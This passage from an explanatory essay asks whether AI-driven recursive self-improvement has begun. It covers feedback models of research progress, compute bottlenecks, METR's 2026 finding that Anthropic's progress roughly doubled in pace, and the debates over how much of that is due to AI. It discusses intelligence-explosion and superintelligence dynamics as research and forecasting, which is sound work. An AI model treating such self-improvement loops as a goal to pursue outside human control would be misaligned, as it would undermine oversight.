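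Burtsev says an AI's improvement starts to amplify itself when this number passes 1, "not when it reaches a particular level of intelligence." A fairly modest AI could pass the threshold in a lab that makes good use of its ideas, while a far more capable one could fall short in a lab that doesn't.

Fast progress doesn't prove that a lab has passed the threshold, a reproduction number of 1. In the basic version of the model, more staff and chips speed up everything, including the exhaustion of easy ideas, so they leave the reproduction number unchanged. A rich lab at 0.8 can therefore progress much faster than a poorer lab at 1.25. When the number is just above 1, the amplification is so weak that it looks like ordinary progress. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast gains can compound. If the number is 1.5 and improvements take six months to lead to better research, the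 effect of an extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers the lab adds.

Labs also learn from one another. Suppose each gain at either of two labs leads to 0.7 further gains at that lab and 0.4 at the other. Neither lab could sustain the loop alone, but together they can, because each gain leads to 1.1 further gains in total. Someone who audited each lab separately would wrongly conclude that the loop was not sustaining itself.

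Burtsev also simulates how feedback of different strengths would change when AGI and superintelligence arrive, assuming each improvement takes half a year to feed back into research.

| Feedback | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Reproduction number always below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 8.4 | 2.7 |
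| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These numbers are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to fit surveys of experts and picked the feedback strengths, which nobody has measured, to produce different patterns. Comparing the rows is still useful. Feedback that never sustains itself brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In the middle row, the reproduction number rises above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, so a self-sustaining phase could begin and end before AI reached human level. The number falls back because the model gives each research approach a limit, and ideas become much harder to find near it. A new approach could raise the limit and start another self-sustaining phase.

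### How short can each round get?

The equation behind r treats improvement as continuous, but each AI must be built before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time and argues that it largely determines how explosive growth can become.

Suppose every generation takes six months and squares the level of the one before. Starting from 2, capability reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after two years. The percentage growth is larger in every generation, but capability is finite at every date. It could become infinite in a finite time only if the generations themselves kept getting shorter, quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely in practice, so growth that is faster than exponential but never heads for infinity becomes the normal form of an intelligence explosion. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent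 1 + λ − β, which is a different quantity from λ/β but passes 1 at the same point.)

One version of this problem is that training runs take months. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. They expect the need for training to delay an explosion more than prevent it, perhaps making the transition from full automation to superhuman AI up to three times as long.

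Ord expects the runs to reach some minimum length. Progress could then plausibly start out exponential at a human pace, accelerate as AI shortens the generations, settle into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. On this account the acceleration is temporary. A lab measuring its returns during that period would find them well above the threshold, but they would not last.

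Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on returns at levels that nobody has reached yet. An estimate of r or k is still evidence about whether the loop is sustaining itself at the time of measurement.

### Could AI researchers manage without more chips?

AI can supply labor, but AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. If a lab gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

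How much this matters depends on how well labor can substitute for compute. At one extreme, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about the ones they run. At the other, every idea takes a fixed amount of compute to test, so extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use. In the second case, gains in AI capability would add less to research effort as AI labor grew, and a loop that had been sustaining itself would no longer do so.

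Eth and Davidson offer several replies. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Plentiful AI labor could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully, and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear. Research could also shift toward work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts and tools for existing models.

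The argument that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments assumes that experiments of a fixed size stay useful. But if a lab's best model is vastly larger than GPT-3, the lab may learn very little from an experiment on a model the size of GPT-3, however little compute it takes. Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion. If a useful experiment has to be, say, 1% of the size of a frontier run, and the lab keeps using all of its chips for each frontier run, it can run no more useful experiments than before.

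There is little evidence on how well labor and compute can substitute for each other. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues read the same work as suggesting that an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. It is unknown whether they must. Extrapolation from very small models already works for some purposes, and AI researchers might find better ways to extrapolate.

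Compute could also hold back the loop by limiting the gains from better algorithms. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute and fairly small ones when they don't. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either software efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and raising it further does nothing. Even a perfect algorithm designer would then have to wait for more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because their employers kept scaling up, and that a lab with a fixed stock of chips might look for different ones and find them.

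A company could test this directly by giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute and comparing what they achieve. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers instead how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until someone does either, the compute objection is a good reason to doubt that r is above 1 on fixed hardware, but not enough to conclude that it is below 1.

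### A second, stricter onset

Takeoff in the onset sense begins when k rises above zero. A stricter onset, based on the models, would be k = 1, where the loop sustains itself because each round of improvement causes another at least as large without added outside inputs. In principle, a company could check whether it had reached this point by freezing its staff and chips. Progress that then held steady or sped up would show that the loop was sustaining itself, while a slowdown would show that progress had depended on outside inputs.

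Bostrom's crossover, after which a system's own actions drive most of its improvement, falls between the two. In the toy model it comes at about k = 0.5, where feedback accounts for half of the total gain. AI could therefore drive most of its own progress and still depend on people to hire more researchers and buy more chips.

The stricter onset doesn't require AGI or full automation of research, because a loop that includes people can pass the threshold if they make good use of what AI adds. Full automation doesn't guarantee it either. If r is below 1, progress would still slow down even if machines did all the designing, as Good imagined. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion, but the acceleration would also have to be strong enough, and last long enough, to compress years of progress into months.

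The stricter onset could also be awkward to date. AI can begin to improve AI only once, but a loop might pass k = 1, fall below it when one line of research runs out, and pass it again with the next. The effects on everyone else might not closely follow the threshold either. By Ord's reckoning, a lab whose feedback settled at a constant tenfold speedup would make a decade of progress every year, and this could happen with k at 0.9, below the threshold.

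## Has takeoff already begun?

A frontier AI company is unlikely to freeze its staff and chips to test whether its progress would continue, so evidence about a self-sustaining loop has to come from elsewhere. Few people still dispute that AI contributes to AI development. Even Naam, who argues against an intelligence explosion in a September 2026 essay, begins by granting that AI is already helping to improve itself. People disagree about how much difference that help makes, and since November 2026 much of the debate has centered on one investigation of one company.

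### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up R&D at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

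METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. To answer the first question, it used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Steady exponential progress forms a straight line on such an index, which bends if progress accelerates. METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025. It could include models that Anthropic never released because it had the dates when most employees could first use them.

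| What METR compared | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4× |
| The team's overall judgment | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise |

In the main analysis, Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in one year as in the two years before. dprkay, a LessWrong commenter who redrew METR's chart several ways, uses a recent slope of about 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), which would make the earlier slope about 15.

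The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and takes the choice of models as given. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9. METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. It offered two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

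The index alone therefore doesn't establish a doubling. Even so, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Their judgment drew on evidence that Anthropic did not let them publish.

The newer internal models make it hard to explain the bend as only a one-time jump, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos models were such a jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. dprkay found that a compromise, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one, also fits the chart quite well. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice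 the old one. A pace that kept rising would be better evidence of a strengthening loop than one bend followed by a straight line, but the chart has too few models and error bars too wide to distinguish the two.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it was substantially uncertain. But it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

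*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, puts a number on this guess. It estimates that AI by itself now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Splitting the doubling multiplicatively gives nearly the same answer: AI would account for a factor of 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else for a factor of about 1.15.

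Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that some experiments never used to get done because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI has let people test far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

A rival explanation doesn't depend on coding agents. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not. Each company has had one such acceleration, and Anthropic's may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), about a year later. This explanation is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered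 in late 2025, but not with its view that AI now accounts for most of the speedup. Cotra notes in a commentary on the report that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the second view.

The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and covered most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds.

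Outsiders have to rely on METR's word, though METR is careful and none of this makes its judgment wrong. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

In one case, METR could compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of its speedup from AI. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development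 amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a formal threshold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning line.

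### What the companies report about themselves

METR's twofold figure is smaller than almost every number the companies have published about their own work.

| Measure | Figure | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, from low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines, not how much they matter |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8× the 2024 level in spring 2026 | Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates productivity |
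| Output with Mythos Preview, by Anthropic researchers' own estimate | About 4× in March 2026 | Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower |
| Speed at their own work, by Anthropic staff's estimate | About 12× in October 2026 | Informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence |
| Anthropic R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | About 26% in August 2026, from about 1% early in the year | Measures who did the work, not how much it sped up progress |
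| OpenAI agents' work per day of human research | Three days in September 2026 | OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures |

The gains from AI are smaller on measures closer to what matters for takeoff. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but a researcher who can start ten experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for chips to run them. The gain in the next model's capability may be a factor of two, so the figures for code and for progress can both be right. In the METR note on Anthropic's coding figures, Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

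The self-reports deserve the least weight. The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, who compared what they produced using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. Anthropic itself says that many of them may not have thought hard about the question. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. The October figure of 12 comes from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions.

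The rise from 1% to 26% is the figure that most directly measures AI taking over the work, and some forecasters have extrapolated from it. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, calculated that if the trend in Anthropic's data continues, Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to full automation by the end of that year. But the trend covers only months, and companies presumably hand over the easiest work first, so a lab could move quickly from 1% to 26% and then slowly through the rest.

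OpenAI published its figures in September, saying that its researchers use coding agents all day, often several at once, and are contributing code faster and running more experiments. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's claim that agents now do three days of work for every one its human researchers do. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's chart that spending on tokens doubled between July 10 and August 15, to $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. These figures mostly describe how much the company uses AI, so they could keep rising while the benefit leveled off. OpenAI warned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its measures. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

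OpenAI's second report, in November, added a company version of the capabilities index to its measures of agent use, code and experiments, and looked at where agents still perform unevenly. If more companies publish an index like this, outsiders will at least be able to see whether the bend at Anthropic also appears elsewhere. But METR's update on public models that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

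### Looking for the speedup in public discoveries

Another approach uses public records instead of company data. If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should be arriving faster. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), a METR study from August, looks for this in records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

Nobody can redact a published theorem, so such records are a useful check on the companies' accounts. But they are better evidence of what AI can do than of whether it is improving itself. More theorems or reported software flaws would show that AI has become useful to mathematicians and security researchers, which could happen even if people made every improvement to the models. Algorithms is the closest of the three fields to AI development, because a better algorithm can make training or running a model cheaper.

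The discoveries most relevant to takeoff are also the least likely to appear in public records. A company that finds a more efficient way to train models has good reason to keep it secret, so AI research inside the labs could double in speed without the public records showing it. Public records can also make progress look faster than it is. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers in October, two months after the study, the count of new mathematical results jumped on a day the company had chosen. A trend fitted through that month would partly reflect OpenAI's publishing schedule as well as the pace of mathematical progress.

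### The case that this is the onset

The strongest argument for reading METR's findings as the start of takeoff comes from Cotra (2026). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* argues that a doubling of overall progress is much more significant than it sounds, because AI must be speeding up the researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

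Suppose effective compute used to double four times a year, with two doublings from more training compute and two from better software. If that pace has doubled, there are now eight doublings a year. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so it still supplies two, and software must supply the other six, three times as many as before. If software had supplied two-thirds of the old progress instead of half, it would need to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a software speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

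Software progress depends on compute for experiments as well as on researchers' labor, and Cotra assumes a simple model in which the two are equally important:

software progress ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup. Doubling the pace of software progress takes 4 times the labor and tripling it takes 9 times. Cotra's range of 4 to 9 comes from these two cases.

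The same steps can be run on METR's other figures. This table assumes that software used to supply half of all progress.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (METR's lower figure) | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.7× (AI's part, by the AI Futures Project's estimate) | 2.4× | 5.8× |
| 2× (METR's central judgment) | 3× | 9× |
| 3× (METR's higher figure) | 5× | 25× |

Squaring magnifies uncertainty, so an uncertainty of a little over twofold in METR's estimate becomes nearly tenfold in the answer. The answer also depends on weighting labor and compute equally. If labor counted for 70% and compute for 30%, tripling software progress would take about 4.8 times the labor instead of 9 times.

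Cotra then raises the figure, because improvements get harder to find as software advances. In the past, hiring and new chips made up for this and kept the pace steady. A lab that now finds improvements two or three times as fast also uses up the easy ones that much faster, so its research effort has to grow faster too. Hiring hasn't sped up to match, so AI's contribution must keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months it may need to be about 10 times, though substantially more or less is plausible.

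A tenfold uplift in this sense achieves more than a tenfold increase in staff would, and possibly more than any amount of hiring could, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which every researcher at Anthropic lives through ten days for each day outside.

The calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence that AI did. If the acceleration came mainly from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, researchers could be getting much less help from AI than Cotra calculates. The staff polls offer a partial check, with a figure of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to 10. The closeness is probably luck, given how loose the polls are, but a typical answer of 1.5 would have been a serious problem for the argument.

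Forecasters who had thought about this for years were surprised. Less than three months before METR's report, the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. They all now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows down, in 2027 there will be AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Mowshowitz was less surprised, and thought people inside the labs had been saying much the same for some time.

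Cotra's subtitle goes further and says that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The skeptics dispute whether it will compound.

### Naam's case against

Naam published his essay on September 27, less than six weeks before METR's report. He expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he calculates from the data then available that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away." A self-sustaining loop has k = 1, so his estimate amounts to a k of about 0.1 to 0.2. By the toy formula 1/(1 − k), feedback that weak would eventually make progress only 11% to 25% faster.

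METR's report most directly challenges Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration, because it found one, at least at Anthropic and on benchmarks. Naam hadn't overlooked anything obvious, since much of the evidence was still internal to the company. He could answer that a steeper straight line shows faster progress but not *runaway* progress, and METR's chart doesn't refute that.

METR's findings weaken Naam's argument that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, but they don't refute it. METR found that progress roughly doubled in speed while training compute grew no faster than before. Compute was still growing very fast, though, and Anthropic was also hiring. Nobody has shown that the new pace would continue without more chips and staff.

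Several of his other points still hold. He argued that real research is harder than benchmarks, and METR's result is about well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR listed this as a reason it might be overstating the acceleration. He also cited OpenAI's data as a sign of how weak the loop is, and METR's assessment does not address that data because it covered only Anthropic.

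Naam also argued that ideas get harder to find, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. Nothing in METR's report undermines this, and Cotra's last step depends on it. Naam expects the rising difficulty to make the loop fade, while Cotra infers from it that AI's contribution must already be very large. They can both be right, since a lab could get an enormous uplift from AI and need nearly all of it to stay at its new speed.

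The figure of 5 to 10 is harder to judge. If AI has made software progress two to three times as fast, and that is the long-run effect of the feedback, the toy formula gives a k of 0.5 to 0.67. The loop would then need to be only 1.5 to 2 times stronger. But some of the speedup may be temporary. When a very useful tool arrives suddenly, research effort jumps and progress surges, then slows as researchers use up the ideas the tool brought within reach. A loop as weak as Naam's could produce such a surge for about a year.

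Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, goes through the loop link by link. He concludes that the first link, from more capable AI to more research labor, is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large increase in labor. For the second link, from more labor to more total research effort, a twofold speedup without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra labor achieves little unless compute also grows faster. It doesn't rule out a compute bottleneck that limits progress later, which Davidson had always considered more plausible.

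The third link, from research effort to more capable AI, looks only a little stronger than before. But Davidson argues that if progress accelerated without AI adding much labor, then roughly the same effort must have produced much more progress, so the returns to research must be higher than people thought. Those higher returns would make the loop stronger once AI does start adding labor. So whether or not AI caused the acceleration, some part of the loop is stronger than it looked in September.

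Davidson concludes that whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute "still could go either way." His view differs from those of both Naam and the AI Futures Project.

### Loose, strict and self-sustaining

On the loose criterion, that AI speeds up AI R&D, takeoff has begun. It had begun before METR's assessment, which mainly changes how much that answer matters. Even if AI accounts for only 80% of METR's lower figure of 1.3, it would be making Anthropic's overall progress about 23% faster, far more than the 0.05% that Google's engineers would gain from a slightly faster search engine. The objection that AI's contribution is too small to call "takeoff" is therefore weaker in late 2026 than it was in 2023, when that contribution was a few pasted snippets of code.

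Takeoff has not begun by the strict criterion, which requires AI to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. METR believed in October that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. At OpenAI, people still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" to METR, which suggested that such contributions could come soon. But AI could make many of these contributions to a process that people still run before it could develop a successor on its own.

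It is uncertain whether the loop has become self-sustaining, but the public evidence suggests it probably hasn't. A loop with k well below 1 can double the pace of progress, so the doubling doesn't show that anyone has crossed the threshold. Showing that would require the new pace to hold or keep rising without more staff or chips, and Anthropic was still adding both. METR described compounding acceleration as a concern about what might happen next, not as a finding.

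The guess is weak because the loop seems to be getting stronger quickly. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 by November. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears more directly on the self-sustaining onset than anything else in the assessment, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis behind it.

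## Why is the line between takeoff and steady progress hard to draw?

More data from inside Anthropic would settle some of these disagreements, such as whether AI or hiring caused most of the speedup. But only a better definition of "takeoff" would help settle whether AI doing 26% of a company's research work counts as one.

### No first day

Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 was up from about 1% in March. If the share rose evenly, it rose by about a sixth of a percentage point a day. Nobody would say that takeoff began between a Monday and a Tuesday because the share went from 9.9% to 10.1%, and the same goes for every other pair of consecutive days. Philosophers call this the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet taking grains one after another eventually leaves no heap.

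The paradox shows that any cut-off on such a scale is somebody's choice. It doesn't show that 1% and 26% are alike, and a chosen line can be sensible, as a voting age of 18 is. But people have chosen very different lines, as the loose and strict criteria for recursive self-improvement (RSI) show. METR's July 2026 note lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who count any feedback. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the LessWrong user invertedpassion (2026) similarly argues that a crude form of RSI is already happening and will simply become more sophisticated and much larger.

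The least arbitrary cut-off is k = 1, because a loop with k above 1 behaves differently from one that fades. Nobody can measure k well, though. Anyone can check whether AI helps to build AI, but it has done so for years, and knowing this is little help in predicting what will happen next.

### The knee that moves

A steady exponential curve has no "knee", or point where it turns sharply upward after a long flat stretch. It can still seem to have one on a chart, and some people look for the start of takeoff there. If AI capability, on some scale, doubled every year from the start of 2016 to the start of 2026, it would grow about a thousandfold. On an ordinary linear chart of those years, the curve would run along the bottom edge for most of the period. It would reach a tenth of the chart's height in September 2022, 3.3 years before the right-hand edge, and then shoot up. A viewer might connect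 the turn with the launch of ChatGPT that November.

Extending the chart to the start of 2036, with the same yearly doubling, moves the knee to September 2032. Everything before 2026, including the supposed takeoff, then lies flat along the bottom, at no more than a thousandth of the chart's height. The knee is always about 3.3 doublings before the end of the chart, so its date depends on the end date chosen for the chart.

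A logarithmic scale gives each doubling the same height, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line with no knee. A capabilities index works in much the same way, so a bend in it means that the pace has changed, but the bend can be gradual. If growth speeds up smoothly, the line curves a little everywhere, and an analyst who fits two straight pieces to it has to choose where they meet.

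Runaway growth doesn't give us a starting point either, because its mathematically special date comes at the end. In the 60-month example, that date is month 60, and month 0 is an arbitrary place to start counting.

### Steam engines that built steam engines

In August 2026 Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a summit in Berkeley that the industry was betting that AI could design and improve its own next generation, and called this the largest scientific bet in human history. Sekhon added that the idea wasn't really new, since people had used steam engines to make the next steam engines.

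If takeoff only requires a tool to help make a better tool, Sekhon is right, and something like takeoff began in the age of steam. Steam engines supplied power whereas AI supplies ideas, but this difference is also one of degree, because chip-design software has long worked out details that engineers would otherwise have worked out themselves. The strength of the feedback distinguishes the cases better. A better steam engine made the next one a little easier to build, but the inventors, the iron and the coal still came from elsewhere.

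Huxiu's *DeepMind首席战略官称AI资本投入为人类史上最大赌注* (2026), a Chinese essay that reports the speech, sorts RSI into four levels by how much people are still involved in the work. It says AI has reached only the first two, and argues that such a loose term suits companies raising money because nobody can prove them wrong. That criticism of the term is fair, although Sekhon did concede that AI's revenue doesn't yet cover the investment.

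### What else can bend the line

Researchers who have chosen a definition of takeoff still have to determine whether it has begun. The usual evidence is an index of AI progress that starts rising faster, but AI's help with research is only one of several possible causes.

| Cause | First sign | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| One unusually large training run | A model well above the old line | Models of ordinary size land back on the line |
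| A new training method | A steeper line | The slope eases once developers have scaled the method up |
| A firm catching up with its rivals | A steeper line for that firm | The slope eases when it draws level |
| Faster growth in staff or experiment compute | A steeper line | The slope lasts as long as the faster growth does |
| AI speeding up research | A steeper line | The slope holds, or steepens again if the loop is getting stronger |

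For the first few months, these can all look the same.

A new training method has already helped cause one acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence that three had sped up. Two straight lines fitted those three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. This speedup is at least as large as the one METR later estimated at Anthropic, but it began in 2024, before studies had clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. It also had no single cause. Within the same few months, developers began using reasoning text, more reinforcement learning (RL) and more computing power for each answer.

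A method may also speed up progress only temporarily. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the length of tasks that AI can complete, notes that growth in this length had sped up from about threefold to tenfold a year. Its author expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

A field can seem to accelerate even when no firm in it is growing at a faster rate than before. If two companies start with revenues of 10 and 1 and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year respectively, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found this effect in the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024,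 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the rise in the growth rate occurred because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total.

Compute for experiments is the hardest cause to separate from AI's help. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute at Anthropic, and Cotra's estimate of how much AI multiplies research labor assumed that experiment compute grew no faster either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts Cotra's assumption. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

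The equation behind this is

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labor and experiment compute both triple, software progress triples too, and labor accounts for 55% of the gain in multiplicative terms. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% would put AI's share at about 44%.

METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because "due to AI" is ambiguous. If Anthropic assigned more chips to research *because* AI had made them more useful there, neither part of the speedup would have happened without AI. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for judging whether the loop sustains itself, since a self-sustaining loop has to continue without added chips.

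Human experts are another outside input. According to invertedpassion, companies that write training tasks for AI labs now form an industry worth about $10 billion. They hire specialists in fields such as private equity to design realistic exercises, and AI agents have begun to help, for example by interviewing the specialists. If the next model improves because of such an exercise, the improvement comes partly from the specialist, partly from the AI interviewer and partly from the company's spending.

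### How long a doubling stays hidden

Even a perfect index with a single cause would take time to reveal a change of pace. Anthropic's index rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Imagine that one day this rate doubles. From then on, the new trend pulls away from the old line by

13.6 / 12 ≈ 1.1 points a month

Individual models scatter around the trend. If the standard deviation is 3 points, about two-thirds of them fall within 3 points of the line, and an analyst who wants to see a gap of two standard deviations, or 6 points, has to wait 5.3 months.

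| New pace | Gap opened each month | Months until the gap reaches 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 0.3 points | 17.6 |
| 1.5× | 0.6 points | 10.6 |
| 2× | 1.1 points | 5.3 |
| 3× | 2.3 points | 2.6 |

By the time the doubling is detectable, capability has already risen by 12 points, which used to take ten and a half months. The wait can be longer in practice, because analysts get a new measurement only when a new model comes out. If that happens every two months, even the pooled results don't pass two standard deviations until the third model, in month six.

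A lower bar would give earlier warnings, but more of them would be false. Even with the bar at two standard deviations, about one model in 44 will land that far above an unchanged trend by luck. Among ten models, there is about a one in five chance that at least one will.

A model 6 points above the trend line might also reflect a one-time jump. If the pace has doubled, the gap will grow to 12 points after another 5.3 months, whereas after a jump it will stay at 6. Telling the two apart with the same confidence takes nearly 11 months from the day the pace changed. The task is easier in this example than in practice because the analyst knows the old slope exactly, whereas Anthropic had to estimate it from eight models.

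### Mythos Preview, one point above the line

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and introduced its index in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. The index combines scores from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, as one might compare students who sat different exams.

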